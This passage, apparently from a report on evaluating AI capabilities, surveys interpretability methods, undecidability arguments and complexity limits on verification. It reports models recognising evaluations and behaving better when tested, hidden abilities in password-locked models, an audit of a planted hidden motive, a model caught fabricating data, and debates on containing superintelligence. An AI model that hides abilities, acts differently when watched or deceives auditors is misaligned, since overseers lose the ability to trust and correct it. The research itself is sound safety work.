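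Some dangerous capabilities are much easier to specify than others. A digital signature scheme such as HAWK comes with a program that accepts or rejects signatures, so "the model produces a forged signature that the program accepts" is an exact statement. Breaking into a particular piece of software or factoring a particular number can be specified just as exactly. The main obstacle in these cases is the amount of computation a proof would need, which hardness theorems suggest can be very large. Success at persuasion, deception or helping with a biological weapon depends on what happens to people or in a laboratory, so a proof about the network would first need an agreed mathematical model of those outcomes.

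## What interpretability shows about the capabilities of large models

Nobody has a description of a large language model that predicts its answer to any input, comparable to Nanda and colleagues' formula for a network trained on addition modulo 113. Researchers can, however, read parts of a large model's internal activity. A probe can show that a piece of information is present, and an intervention that alters the activity can show that the information affects the output. Circuit tracing follows some of the steps from a prompt to an answer.

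### Information a model holds but may not use

A language model turns each word-piece of a prompt into a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer revises. A probe is a simple formula for reading one fact from such a list. It multiplies each number by a fixed factor, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Researchers set the factors using labelled examples and leave the model unchanged. Because the formula can do so little computation, if a probe is accurate, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to determine the fact.

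In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect whether a request requires information from outside the model, calculation or other processing, or an action that changes something in the world, such as booking a flight. Naming the element with the symbol Fe requires none of these, while finding this month's utility bills and paying the largest requires all three.

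The researchers trained the probes on 1,600 requests, reading each model's state just before it began to answer, and tested them on 920 others. They also asked the models the questions directly, with four worked examples in the prompt. An answer counted as correct only if all three parts were right, and a random guess would be correct one time in eight.

| Model | Probe | Best classifier that sees only the text | Model asked directly |
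|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 percentage points, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on 1,600 examples and the models were given four. A classifier with no access to a model's internals scored 86% (middle column), so wording alone could explain much of the probes' success.

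To check this, the researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. This sounds like a request to check a warehouse, but it already contains the answer. On these requests, the probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, while the best text-only classifier reached 39%. The probes were evidently detecting something beyond the wording, though less reliably than the main results suggest.

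Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool. A model's internal state might indicate that a request needs a web search, but the model could still answer from memory. A model might also recognise what a task requires without being able to do it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't read. This is an example of Mahran's point that a tool can't rule out distinctions it can't detect.

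### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

Interventions can provide stronger evidence. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then used numbers specifying colour and size to prompt for small blue circles, which the generators had never seen. A separate network judged the results.

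The researchers saved copies of each network during training and tried three ways of getting a small blue circle from them:

- They gave an ordinary prompt.
- They exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7.
- They changed the network's internal activity as it drew, adding or subtracting the components that corresponded to particular concepts, such as blue.

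Of five networks trained from different starting points, some reached nearly 100% accuracy with ordinary prompts after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five could draw small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.

Adding extra blue achieved nothing before about 6,000 training steps, and both methods started to work at about the same point in every network, so the extra blue alone does not seem to explain the success. In a further experiment, the researchers took the part that reads the prompt from a fully trained network and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from about the same point onward could then draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts. Before the swap, these copies could already combine small with blue, but the prompt was not yet properly connected to that ability. This is a latent capability, and the researchers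 could observe when it appeared.

Vague training data made the problem worse. In a version of the experiment with triangles, the researchers hid the colour word in half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked for blue ones. Three of five networks still failed with ordinary prompts after 2,000 training steps, while exaggerated prompts worked perfectly after about 1,000.

The effect also appeared with photographs of celebrities. A network that had not trained on images of women wearing hats still failed to produce them from ordinary prompts after 2 million training steps, but interventions on its internal activity did produce them. An evaluator who used only ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the network lacked the ability, and more training would not have corrected the mistake.

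Park and colleagues suspect that generative models in general acquire abilities before ordinary prompts can bring them out, but they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures. The closest parallels in language models come from finished models, so they don't show when in training an ability arises. Choo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that facts present in a model's internal activity often don't appear in its answers. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models also had abilities that ordinary prompts missed, but only because researchers had hidden them.

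The experiment also gives weaker support for interpretability than it first appears to. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked as well as changing the network's internal activity, so an evaluator without access to the internals could have found the ability by trying odd prompts. And the researchers already knew which ability they were looking for.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

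An intervention can show that an ability exists without explaining how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to explain individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the model's neurons with 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For each prompt, software maps which features influence one another and the word the model outputs.

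When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the answer was not simply memorised from a similar sentence. A shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin also operated alongside this route. To test the explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated California features identified from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento.

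This kind of evidence can help distinguish a general method from memorised answers. A model that works out the state first should also succeed with untested cities, as long as it knows the state and its capital. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect success with other cities.

Tracing can also reveal things that researchers did not expect. Lindsey and colleagues had thought the model improvised its rhymes, but they found signs of planning in about half of the poems they examined. In one couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and changing those features changed the line's ending.

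Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each map covers one prompt, and because it takes the model's attention as given, it doesn't explain why the model drew on one earlier word and not another. The published examples are the successes, which the researchers call a biased sample.

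### How much remains unread

To find features, researchers train a "dictionary" of patterns that add up to approximately the model's internal activity:

activity = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + … + error

Each *f* is a pattern in the dictionary, and each *a* is how strongly that pattern is active. At any moment, *a* is zero for most patterns. The error is whatever the dictionary doesn't capture. Lindsey and colleagues include it in their maps so the totals add up, but they can't interpret it.

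In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If that guess is right, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

Larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the error is still significant and "shows no signs of going away". The team had spent much of 2024 on dictionaries and came to doubt that reducing the error was a useful measure of progress, because nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. The remaining error might be harmless noise or might include a rare skill, and researchers can't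 find out which by checking every possible input, as they could with the addition network.

### Unstable circuits and competing explanations

The explanations that researchers do find can depend on how they searched for them. To find a circuit for recognising crocodiles, for example, software runs a network on a set of crocodile pictures and keeps the parts that seem to matter. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Circuits* that swapping a few pictures for equally good ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

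Their remedy is to run the search many times, each time on a random part of the example set, and keep only the components that nearly every run selects. If each run drops a share *p* of the examples, and a component has to appear in more than a share *τ* of the runs, the result is guaranteed to withstand this many changes to the examples:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

The usual settings for images were *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95. These give 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. With the same *τ*, a guarantee against 59 changes would require dropping 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large set. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates the shares from 1,000 runs.

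The stable circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model and the largest tested, they did the same tasks equally well with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In image networks, they were also more accurate, scoring 95% on standard pictures compared with 83% for ordinary circuits.

That accuracy figure can mislead because the researchers test each circuit only on pictures of its own subject. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On one set of difficult pictures, the stable circuits scored 94% while the full network scored 7%. A circuit that succeeds where the network nearly always fails is a poor guide to what the network will do. The guarantee that the search gives a consistent result is useful, but a consistent result can still be a wrong explanation.

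More than one explanation can also fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

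Most of these explanations are incompatible. According to one, the network computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. According to another, it computes "A but not B" and "B but not A". Méloux and colleagues looked for these two methods directly and found both in the same network, in 159 different arrangements. Both passed a standard test in which researchers change an internal value and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

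Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number was 38 with hidden layers of two neurons and 910,000 with hidden layers of five. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model trained on a huge range of tasks might allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that someone would need to show why the problem would go away.

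One practical view is that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. By that standard, having several explanations is no problem for XOR, because they all predict the same answers. It is a problem for capabilities if one explanation implies that a model can solve a whole class of untested problems and another implies that it can't.

### Looking for capabilities nobody has named

Probes, interventions and circuit tracing usually start from a fact, concept or behaviour a researcher has chosen, so they are best suited to testing whether a model has a particular capability. Like behavioural tests, they provide better evidence that a capability is present than that it is absent, and they don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. If Park and colleagues' interventions had failed, another method might still have brought out the ability.

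Feature dictionaries partly answer the listing question. Software finds the patterns before anyone works out what they represent. A person labeling one feature a minute without a break would need 57 years to label 30 million, so Anthropic has AI models write the labels. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that dictionaries often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for, but were good at finding things researchers didn't expect, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

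A list of a model's features gives only limited evidence of its capabilities. A feature for nerve agents shows only that the model represents the subject, as any model trained on news articles probably does. A dangerous skill might also consist of an unusual combination of ordinary features and so have no entry of its own. Researchers derive the list from the model's activity on a sample of text, so it may contain no features related to a skill that the sample doesn't require. The list is useful mainly for suggesting what to test next.

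Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer approach that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One copy of the model writes a description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information, and nobody needs to specify in advance what it should mention.

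These descriptions indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that Anthropic uses to measure coding ability. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One included the false statement that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Generating descriptions for every word of a long transcript would take too much computation. Like a feature dictionary, the descriptions can cover only activity that some input has produced.

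### A reliable scan or one safeguard among several

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. In his 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal to an MRI scan that could find a wide range of problems in a model, along with its "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". He said he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years. He also hoped it would reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

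Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had once held a similar view. In 2025 he argued that interpretability is worth pursuing but is unlikely to give high confidence that a very advanced system is safe. One reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. Someone who finds no circuit for deception may have missed one, and it is unclear whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough to rule one out. He made an exception for breakthroughs by AI systems that do research themselves, because he felt unable to predict their effects.

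Another reason is what Nanda calls the long tail. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by his team, describes networks as having some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Most successes so far have come from the clear structure. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are also found there, but he isn't sure. If he is right, researchers could find the main abilities without understanding the whole network. But any upper limit they set on its abilities would have to allow for what the messy rules might add.

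His team has acted on this view. By December 2025 it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim and turned to solving specific safety problems with the simplest method that works. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and argued for combining several methods.

The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team compared a single pair of prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the clean result was misleading without requiring a full account of the model, and the simple pattern worked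 at least as well as anything from a feature dictionary. Subtracting the pattern might have caused some of the bad behaviour directly, but the DeepMind team doubts this.

Other researchers still want a full account of how models work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what a model is actually doing.

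Amodei still sees the problem as urgent. According to *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of quotations from his January 2026 essay, he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. Anthropic has kept investing in interpretability, and has used the written descriptions of internal activity in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026 Anthropic reported finding a kind of mental workspace in Claude, which the model can use for deliberate reasoning. By reading it, researchers caught the model fabricating data and pursuing a goal they had planted. Most of the processing around this workspace is more automatic, which is compatible with Nanda's view that part of a model is readable and the rest is less so.

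Anthropic's audit experiments give some idea of how far it is from its 2027 goal. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors then tried to identify the motive. Earlier tools had let them do this by tracing the habits to the training data. Without access to that data, auditors succeeded less than 3% of the time with other tools and 12% to 15% of the time with the written descriptions.

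That is a large improvement, but when the method finds nothing, that is still very little evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a hidden motive at 50%, and the method detects such motives 15% of the time when they exist, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance is still 46%.

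## The argument from undecidability

The limits on interpretability described so far are practical, and better tools might remove them. But according to an argument from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out, no tool could ever be good enough. The argument has four steps:

1. An advanced AI system can run any program.
2. Whether a system has a capability depends only on the function it computes, meaning which output it gives for each input.
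3. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This is Rice's theorem.
4. So no method can determine the capabilities of advanced AI systems.

Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in 1953, and nobody disputes it, so if the argument fails, the mistake is in one of the first two steps or in the inference to the conclusion.

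### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code, stops if the algorithm predicts it will run forever, and runs forever if the algorithm predicts it will stop. The prediction is wrong either way, so the algorithm can't exist. Mathematicians call a class of questions undecidable if no single algorithm can answer all of them correctly.

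Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state Rice's theorem using two conditions. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. By the theorem, every property that meets both conditions is undecidable. The ability to add meets both conditions. Having fewer than 100 lines of code is not extensional, and anyone can decide it by counting the lines.

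A small example shows why the theorem is true. This program's ability to add depends on whether a search ever ends:

1. Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers.
2. After finding one, ask the user for two numbers and print their sum.

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that must find a counterexample before it adds can add only if the conjecture is false. Running it for an hour and getting no reply would not show whether it can add, because the search might end a minute later.

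Any other program, T, can take the place of the search. The new program can add if and only if T stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every program, whether it can add would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for translation, chess or any other skill, because a program stuck on its first step has no skills. A silent program does have some properties, such as never printing an insult. For that property, the proof uses a second step that prints an insult, so the program has the property if and only if T runs forever.

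### Alfonseca and colleagues on superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. They imagined a program that first runs T and then carries out a procedure for harming people. This program does harm only if T stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will harm anyone. They then assumed that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, must be able to simulate any program. They concluded that no algorithm could reliably contain a superintelligence.

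They also used Rice's theorem to make an argument directly about capabilities. They argued that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a nontrivial property too.

The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), appeared five years later and is more careful. It describes "total containment" as impossible, where the earlier abstract had just "containment", and explains that many individual programs remain predictable despite Turing's result. It also accepts that approximate methods might work, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

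The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). One of its two main points is that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no algorithm can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem.

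The argument fails as it stands because a single question about a single system can never be undecidable. Undecidability arises only with infinitely many questions. If a yes-or-no question has a definite answer, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives that answer, even if nobody knows which.

An example from Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates the difference. A "busy beaver" is a machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines with the same number of internal states. No single algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states, but each number has an algorithm that can. Alfonseca and colleagues note that these algorithms must become increasingly complex as the number of states grows. In 2021 they reported that about 40 machines with five states remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled all of them in 2024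 with a computer-checked proof.

CSER also argues that a system able to run any program need not do so. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. Engineers could likewise design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. This reply is stronger for harm than for capabilities, because whether a system will do harm depends partly on its propensities, but a user may be able to bring out a capability by giving the system a program to follow.

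### Capabilities with a time limit

The argument's second step is that capabilities depend only on the function a system computes. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts this for many of the traits people care about. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. It computes the same function as a fast version, but he thinks people would consider it less intelligent. If intelligence requires a certain speed, it depends on more than the function a system computes, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Fox conjectures that the same is true of superintelligence and of being a moral machine. Speed can matter morally because an autonomous bus that deliberates too long can kill its passengers.

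These are conjectures about vague words, but Fox's point is stronger for capabilities as evaluators define them, because the background conditions include computing time. For example, "can find this security flaw within an hour" is a claim about speed as well as output.

Fox also proves that a property can be undecidable even if Rice's theorem doesn't cover it. One example is the property of being able to add *and* having an even number of lines. It isn't extensional, because adding a blank line can change whether a program has it. But an algorithm that could decide this property could also decide whether any program can add, by first inserting a blank line if the number of lines is odd, and Rice's theorem rules that out.

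Even limiting a program's running time does not always make its capabilities decidable. Suppose a program receives two numbers of *n* digits. It runs another program, T, for *n* steps, then prints the correct sum if T is still going and a wrong one if T has stopped. The program answers every question fairly quickly. But it can add numbers of every length only if T never stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every choice of T, whether the program has this ability. If T stops after a trillion steps, the program will pass any test that anyone is likely to run.

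The difficulty disappears if the task also has a maximum size. There are finitely many pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits, and testing each one takes a limited time, so an evaluator could in principle try them all.

### Building systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and argue that developers should therefore build systems that can be checked. They define a system as aligned if every output satisfies a "judge", a program that approves or rejects outputs. The same reasoning applies to any capability for which someone can write a judge.

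*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. If inputs are at most *L* bits long, there are about 2^*L* of them. An evaluator could run the network on each one and apply the judge to each output, so the question is decidable, though there are too many inputs to do this in practice.

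They also suggest a less demanding approach, running the judge every time someone uses the network and replacing any rejected output with a harmless one. Like any filter, this puts an upper limit on what the combined system can do, and nobody has to find out what the network can do alone. But it requires a correct judge, and nobody knows how to write one that determines whether an output helps someone design a weapon.

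More broadly, they propose starting from parts that have a desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This works well for stopping, because a finite sequence of steps must stop if each step does. It is much less promising for a ceiling on hacking skill, since two parts that can't hack separately might be able to together.

The guarantee that a system stops is also easy to lose, as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, explains. A language model writes one word-piece at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so the surrounding software cuts it off after a set number of pieces. An agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps, calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop might never end even though each call does. The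 paper proposes a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. Melo and colleagues emphasise that this makes questions about the agent decidable but does not ensure that the answers are reassuring.

### All finite systems, and systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting attention to finite systems does not solve the problem. He agrees that an exhaustive search can in principle check any one fixed, finite system, but argues that a guarantee for an advanced AI has to cover *every* finite system, because the AI may turn itself into a different one.

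His argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every logical statement, whether it is true of all finite structures. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because for any program a logician can write a sentence describing a completed run, and some finite structure fits that description exactly when the program stops. Similarly, a program that eventually stops will finish on any computer with enough memory. Checking one computer is a finite task, but checking whether the program fails to finish on *every* finite computer is the halting problem again.

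This is correct, but an evaluator who wants to know about one model doesn't need to check every finite system, so the reply depends on self-modification.

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change preserves the program's status, meaning that both versions have a given property or both lack it. To prove this, he treats keeping this status as itself a property of programs and applies Rice's theorem to it.

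He concludes that even if a system is known to have the property, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will. This doesn't follow, as his own example shows. In it, the property is answering every input, and the modification removes every answer except one. Anyone who knows that a system has this property can predict that the next version won't. The only undecidable question is whether the original system had the property.

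A different example supports his conclusion. Suppose an assistant can add today but is about to rewrite itself so that it runs T before doing anything else. Whether the next version can add depends on whether T stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every such assistant. So the problem returns if there are no limits on how a system may rewrite itself.

Gumbau Mezquita describes two ways to avoid the problem. A developer can allow only a limited set of changes, or stop the system after each change and check the new version before running it. Companies already do something like the second when they test each new model before release, since a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. They couldn't do this with an AI that retrained itself continuously without pausing for tests.

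### A fixed model and an agent without limits

Today's language models do not satisfy the argument's first step on their own. A model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its prompt and output can receive only finitely many prompts, and it always stops. It can't run a program that needs more steps than its output allows. The proof that one transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt, assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited steps. Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, but it assumes memory that can grow without limit. They note that their result doesn't rule out testing restricted classes of networks.

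For a model with these limits, computability theory does not rule out answering any of the three questions. If someone supplies a finite list of tasks and an exact way of scoring them, an algorithm can list the tasks the model can do, decide whether it can do a given task, and find its highest score under the permitted conditions. Running that algorithm could still take far more resources than anyone has.

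An agent can come closer to satisfying the first step. Suppose software calls a model repeatedly and lets it write files and read them back. If the model follows instructions without mistakes and never runs out of storage or time, the agent can run any program. The theorem then applies even to this one agent, because users can give it infinitely many different instructions. No algorithm can decide, for every instruction, whether the agent will eventually finish.

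There might also be a single question about such an agent that nobody can settle by proof from the usual axioms. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that for any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list, some program runs forever but no proof from the axioms shows that it does. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a recent paper in PNAS Nexus, uses the results of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. But an agent that can run a program of the kind Gödel's theorem implies won't necessarily run one, and most jobs that people give to agents don't require it.

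Real agents also have finite memory. A closed, deterministic computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or repeat a state. This makes its behaviour decidable, but the number of states is too large for that to be useful in practice. Even a million bits, far less than a phone holds, allow 2^1,000,000 states, and Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for something closer to 2^80. An agent with internet access also isn't a closed system. Its behaviour depends on websites and people, which an evaluator would have to model too.

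A limit on time and money is more useful. "Can this agent forge a HAWK signature within 60 hours, using these tools and a prompt of at most 1,000 characters?" covers finitely many prompts and runs of limited length, so the theorem doesn't rule out answering it. "Could it ever forge one?" has no such limit. The first question is usually the one that matters, because people who misuse AI have limited budgets too. But the answer applies only to that budget, and someone has to ask again when computing gets cheaper.

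### Methods that can answer "unknown"

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, always finishes, and always gives a correct yes or no. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that run programs, using the example of whether an agent will stay within its limit for customer refunds. A method can still be useful if it doesn't meet one of these requirements, and the safest option is to let it sometimes answer "unknown."

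For example, a checker could test whether a program can add 23 and 34. It runs the program on that sum for an hour and answers "yes" if the program prints 57. It answers "no" if the code contains no instruction that could print anything. Otherwise it answers "unknown". This checker always finishes and is never wrong. It would answer "unknown" for the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, unless the search ended within the hour.

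Adding rules, such as one that recognises a common kind of endless loop, would let the checker answer in more cases. No finite set of rules can remove every "unknown", but for any one program with a definite answer, someone can always add a rule that gives the correct answer.

It is easier to confirm that a program can do a particular task than that it can't. If a program can add 23 and 34, anyone who runs it and waits long enough will see the answer. If it can't, waiting may never reveal that, and in that case showing it requires an argument about how the program works. Ordinary testing has the same asymmetry. Waiting also can't confirm that a program can do infinitely many sums.

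Another of Gumbau Mezquita's results also does not apply to methods that read the code, such as the rule about printing. He proves that any checker that approves a system after seeing only correct answers to finitely many inputs can approve a system that fails on every other input. The proof assumes that the checker sees only behaviour and that there are infinitely many possible inputs. A checker that examines a model's weights might be able to tell such a system from a correct one.

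*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students to use Rice's theorem to challenge claims of complete guarantees for AI systems. The theorem is a good reason to doubt a company that claims its tool works on every possible program, but a poor reason to doubt proofs about individual programs, such as the compact proofs for small networks.

A checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong, so a method's value depends on how often it gives a definite answer about systems people actually use. Rice's theorem provides no estimate of that. For a question about a large language model and weapons, a correct checker today would nearly always have to answer "unknown", because nobody understands the network well enough or can state the property exactly. Neither problem follows from undecidability.

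## The argument from the cost of checking

Trying every input to a fixed model would take far too long, even though computability theory doesn't rule it out. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 word-pieces, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible prompts of 20 pieces, which is about one sentence. A machine that ran a billion billion prompts every second would need 10^82 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. A machine 100,000 times faster could cover prompts only one piece longer in the same time.

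Trying every possibility is often needlessly slow, though. A computer can sort a list of names without testing every possible order. The argument from cost is that for many questions about neural networks, no method is fast on every network.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. At *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30.

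Satisfiability is the standard example of a hard problem. A formula sets conditions on variables that are each true or false, such as "A or B" and "not both A and C", and the question is whether some choice of values meets them all. Finding such a choice may take a long search, but anyone shown one can quickly check it against the conditions. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, such as this choice of values, that can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it.

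In the class coNP, every "no" has a short certificate. Suppose a model always picks the most likely word-piece, and a program marks its answers. If some 20-piece prompt gets a passing answer, that prompt is a certificate that one exists, but there is no obvious certificate that no prompt passes. If every true claim that no prompt passes had a short certificate, for every network, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most theorists think they are different. So showing that a capability is absent may be harder than showing that it is present, even for someone who can read all the weights.

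### Checking what a network can output

Many networks use units that compute max(0, *x*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. These units can imitate logic. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1:

- "*a* and *b*" is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- "*a* or *b*" is 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*)
- "not *a*" is 1 − *a*

Anyone can turn a Boolean formula into a network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula. Whether a network *ever* outputs 1 is the simplest yes-or-no question about its capabilities, and it is NP-hard because a fast way to answer it would also solve satisfiability.

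*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares neural networks with two simpler kinds of model. One is a decision diagram, a flow chart of questions about the input. The other is a single weighted sum with a threshold, like the probes researchers use to read a model's internal activity. The running example is a system that accepts or rejects journal submissions.

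| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* features of this paper reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most *k* features that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder than NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to acceptance? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

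Answering the second question, much like establishing a ceiling, requires a guarantee over every input that shares certain features. The third is harder because even someone who guesses the right features must check them against every possible value of the others. The last requires an exact count, and such counting problems make up the class #P. Theorists believe #P-complete problems are harder still, though random sampling can estimate the answer unless acceptances are very rare.

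This means that no verifier can be both complete and fast on all networks unless P = NP, which most theorists believe is false. A verifier can still succeed on a particular network, as Hadad and colleagues' did on small image classifiers.

### Finding circuits

Interpretability researchers hope to avoid this work by finding a small circuit that explains a behaviour and studying that instead, but finding the circuit can be just as hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) turns common questions about circuits into exact problems and works out how hard they are to solve. It studies multilayer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form a large part of every transformer.

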